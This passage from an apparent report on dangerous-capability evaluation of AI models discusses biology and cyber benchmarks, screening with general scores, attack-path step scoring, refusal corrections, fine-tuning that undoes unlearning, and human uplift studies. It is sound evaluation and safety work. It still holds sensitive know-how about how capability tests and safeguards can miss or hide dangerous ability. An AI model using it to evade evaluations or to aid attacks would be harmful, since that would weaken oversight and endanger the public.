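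Biology followed general capability more closely in this comparison, at least on automated tests. Anthropic still judged Mythos 5 to be the stronger model in biology, based on other evidence. If that judgment is right, the automated tests missed an important difference. SecureBio, a non-profit that builds biosecurity tests, publishes a Bio Capabilities Index that could help track such differences over time. But the index is calculated with the same method as the ECI, so it also assumes a single ability.

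For cyber risk, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into a Cyber-ECI. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the past trend in cyber scores (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). A jump in general capability could produce the same result, so these leads don't show that cyber skill has diverged from general capability. Most of the benchmarks test exploitation, so the index provides little evidence about models' ability to find weaknesses.

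The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures cyber skill by how long tasks would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the length of task leading models complete 80% of the time doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. For software engineering, AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months, using data published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. At these rates, task length would grow about 5.9-fold a year in cyber and 7.2-fold in software engineering. The difference is small, since leaving out a single model could move AISI's cyber estimate to anywhere from 4.1 to 5.0 months.

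Similar growth rates could reflect one ability or two separate skills improving together. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview then exceeded AISI's trend by a wide margin. AISI doesn't yet know whether this is a one-off jump or a faster trend.

There is less evidence on AI research. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes simplified AI research tasks among its tests of autonomy, alongside software tasks and tests of whether a model could copy itself to other computers. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress, which Anthropic has clarified means progress in aggregate AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. This threshold therefore partly measures general capability. But research also requires judgment, which general benchmarks may not measure, since strong models score near chance on TASTE.

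### General scores as an early warning

General benchmarks are cheap, and developers can run them while a model is still in training. Microsoft runs them in six areas, including general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, and advanced software engineering. Any model that performs at the frontier then gets a deeper assessment of the five risks the company tracks.

This is a trigger based on general capability, though Microsoft does not describe combining the benchmarks into one index. Anthropic does use an index, an internal version of ECI that it introduced in its system card for Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026). In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic tracks this index as part of the AI research assessment to show whether progress is speeding up, not to decide whether a model needs biological or cyber tests.

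Microsoft considers general benchmarks the most useful leading indicator of dangerous capabilities available today, but plans to move towards testing those capabilities directly. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends general benchmarks for a first comparison, but warns that two models with similar general scores can differ in a narrow area relevant to a threat.

Some arithmetic shows how much a general score can settle. Suppose hazardous ability and general capability both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across models, are jointly normal, and correlate at 0.875. That is near the top of the range that Ren and colleagues found for WMDP. For a model with general capability g,

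expected hazard score = 0.875 × g

standard deviation around it = √(1 − 0.875²) = 0.484

A model one standard deviation above average has an expected hazard score of 0.875. If the danger threshold is 1.5, the model has about a 10% chance of crossing it, because it would have to score (1.5 − 0.875) / 0.484 = 1.29 standard deviations above its expected score.

| General capability | Expected hazard score | Chance of exceeding 1.5 |
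|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 1.31 | 35% |
| 2 | 1.75 | 70% |

The general score works well for screening average models but poorly for strong ones. A developer could skip the expensive tests for every model scoring below 0.43 and accept at most a 1% risk that any given one crosses the threshold. About a third of models would still need the tests, including nearly all frontier models. For a model scoring 1, the correlation would have to reach about 0.974 to bring that risk down to 1%.

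A release decision concerns a single model, which may depart from a correlation measured across many. The calculation also assumes that the model resembles the ones used to measure the correlation. A model with extra training in virology or hacking could be far more dangerous than its general score suggests, so these percentages would be too low.

### Following the steps of an attack

If the domains are not single abilities, a test suite needs another basis for choosing tasks. Liu and colleagues recommend choosing tasks that match the steps of a path to harm. Their three ABC-Bench tasks cover part of the path from a digital DNA sequence to physical DNA. When a path requires every step, a model can fail at its weakest step, and an average score hides that weakness. The invented models below attempt a five-step path where each step succeeds or fails independently.

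| | Uneven model | Even model |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate at each step | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90%, 10% | 60% at all five |
| Average | 74% | 60% |
| Success at all five steps | 6.6% | 7.8% |
| Success if a person does the last step, at 90% | 59% | 12% |

The uneven model has a much better average but is slightly less likely to complete the path alone. The main counterargument to relying on a weak step, shown in the last row, is that an attacker may already have the missing skill, hire someone who has it, or use a tool. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that attackers could combine two models with complementary strengths.

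Repeated attempts can also help an attacker. If the attacker can tell whether a step worked and try it ten times, a 10% chance of success becomes 65%, and the uneven model completes the path 43% of the time. A bottleneck is therefore good evidence of safety only if the developer can explain why people, tools and repeated attempts won't remove it.

Meta's Hack The Box test is a good example of measuring steps separately. When a model failed a step, Meta gave it the result of a successful attempt and let it continue. None of the four models fully compromised a machine, but they completed between 41% and 54% of the steps on average. Stopping at the first failure would have left the later steps untested.

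Long simulations are still necessary because small differences at each step compound. AISI's simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. If all steps were equally hard and independent, the models' success rates per step would be 98.4% and 96.3%, so a test of single steps would hardly distinguish them. However, ten attempts each are too few to be sure that the models differ.

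Short tasks are also becoming less useful because models now solve nearly all of them. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in AISI's main cyber suite on every attempt, even with a deliberately low limit on how much text it could process. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes a new benchmark from the testing company Irregular that covers running code on a remote system and reaching a restricted network.

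### Practical tasks and more than one format

Knowledge questions measure only part of what an attacker needs. CWM's results on WMDP biology and BioLP-Bench are one reason to include practical tasks, and the ABC-Bench results are another. Several models had perfect scores on one of the two ABC-Bench tasks with well-documented methods, but models did worst at disguising DNA fragments, for which no published protocol exists. A quiz based on published facts would probably not reveal that weakness.

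Practical tests differ in how much of an attack they cover. Many cyber benchmarks ask for a proof of concept, which shows that a weakness is real but, as Anthropic points out, not that an attacker could use it to cause harm. ExploitBench, which covers 41 weaknesses in a web browser component, instead measures how far a model gets through 16 levels of control, the last of which is running arbitrary code. This scoring can detect progress before a model completes a full attack.

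Evaluators should also test the same ability in several formats. Meta's BioKnowledge test has 200 questions with one correct answer and 100 with several. All four models scored between 69% and 77% on the first set and between 28% and 43% on the second. With a pass mark of 50%, every model would pass the first set and fail the second. The sets contain different questions, so format may not explain the whole gap, but the results show that a percentage threshold means little unless the format is specified.

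Tools can also change results. Scores on LitQA, which asks for facts from specific research papers, rose dramatically when Meta let models search those papers. Meta warns that good tools may hide differences between models. Testing models with and without tools would show how much the tools affect scores.

### Refusal, specialized training and unexpected scores

A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic gave Fable 5 safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. A tester who used only Fable 5 could conclude that the model was incapable of that work. On ABC-Bench's task of disguising DNA fragments, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused on every attempt, so their results provide no evidence of whether they could do it.

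Liu and colleagues correct scores for refusals. Suppose a model refuses 60% of attempts and succeeds at 80% of the rest. Its uncorrected score is 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%, and its corrected score is 80%. The correction assumes that the refused attempts were no harder than the others. This becomes doubtful when refusals are common, so Liu and colleagues flag any result with at least 50% refusals. It is better to test a version of the model with fewer safety restrictions, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends. Evaluators should report that version's results, which measure ability, beside those of the released version, which include the effect of safeguards.

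A model needs new tests after specialized training, even when its general scores barely change. Meta assumed that the attacker would not be an expert in language models, so it did not try retraining CWM for harmful purposes. This weakens its assessment, because anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, and an expert could share the retrained model.

Microsoft screens a model again when fine-tuning uses more than a third of the base model's compute. This rule alone would miss much smaller changes, such as the brief retraining that usually undoes unlearning. A second rule covers significant fine-tuning that might affect a tracked risk, but only for models that have already had a deeper assessment. Applying a rule based on the content of the fine-tuning to all models would catch more of these changes.

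Evaluators should also report how far a model's hazard score is from the one its general capability predicts. In the earlier example, a model at 0.5 on general capability has an expected hazard score of 0.44. If it scores 1.2, it is below the threshold of 1.5 but 0.76 above expectation. A successor with general capability of 1 and the same excess would score about 1.64 and cross the threshold, so reporting the excess in the first model would give the developer a warning one model earlier.

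Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that, in most generations, Claude models have done better at software engineering than their general score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) predicts. Their shortfall in mathematics may be narrowing, so developers can't assume that every such difference will persist in later models.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* shows how to calculate these differences. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 performs on mathematics benchmarks like a typical model with a general index of 160. Epoch AI added 34 benchmarks for cyber risk because the general index contained almost none. Epoch AI also scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace, so the indices can show that a model is unusually strong or weak in one domain, but not whether cyber skill is growing faster than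 general capability.

The excess should never replace the hazard score itself. For example, a model with a general capability score of 2 and a hazard score of 1.6 is below the expected 1.75 but still above the danger threshold.

### Checking scores against what people can do

Benchmark scores are useful for judging misuse risk only if they help predict what people can do with a model. Uplift studies measure what a model adds by comparing people who have access to it with people who have only the internet or other ordinary resources. Chan and colleagues review several such studies and find larger gains on computer-based tasks than on laboratory work.

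In one randomized trial with 153 participants, access to mid-2025 models did not significantly help novices complete laboratory tasks related to producing a virus, although novices with access made modestly more progress on intermediate steps. In a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based biosecurity tasks, novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The studies used different tasks, so the difference between digital and physical work may not fully explain the contrast in results.

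The laboratory trial is a reason not to treat expert-level test scores as proof of danger. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting in the laboratory, the leading model in the original study scored 43.8%, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own fields. A novice may still be unable to carry out the model's advice. But the trial is also weak evidence that today's models are safe, because today's models are much stronger than those of mid-2025. According to a later analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, such trials understate the risk, and practical laboratory skill is less of a barrier than researchers have assumed.

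Uplift also varies with the user. Someone with basic university training in biology may gain more than a novice, because they can ask more precise questions and recognize bad answers. Chan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for different groups of users and for planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure. A suite built from the steps of an attack could use the same divisions. Evaluators could check whether a higher score on a step goes with more human success at that step.

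Even a small laboratory test can show that a benchmark underestimates what a model can do. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write code for a laboratory robot to assemble DNA, with a person passing error messages back to the model. All three attempts succeeded, a higher success rate than in the simulated version. The researchers think this was because the model did not always check its work in the simulation, while in the laboratory it kept revising the code until it ran.
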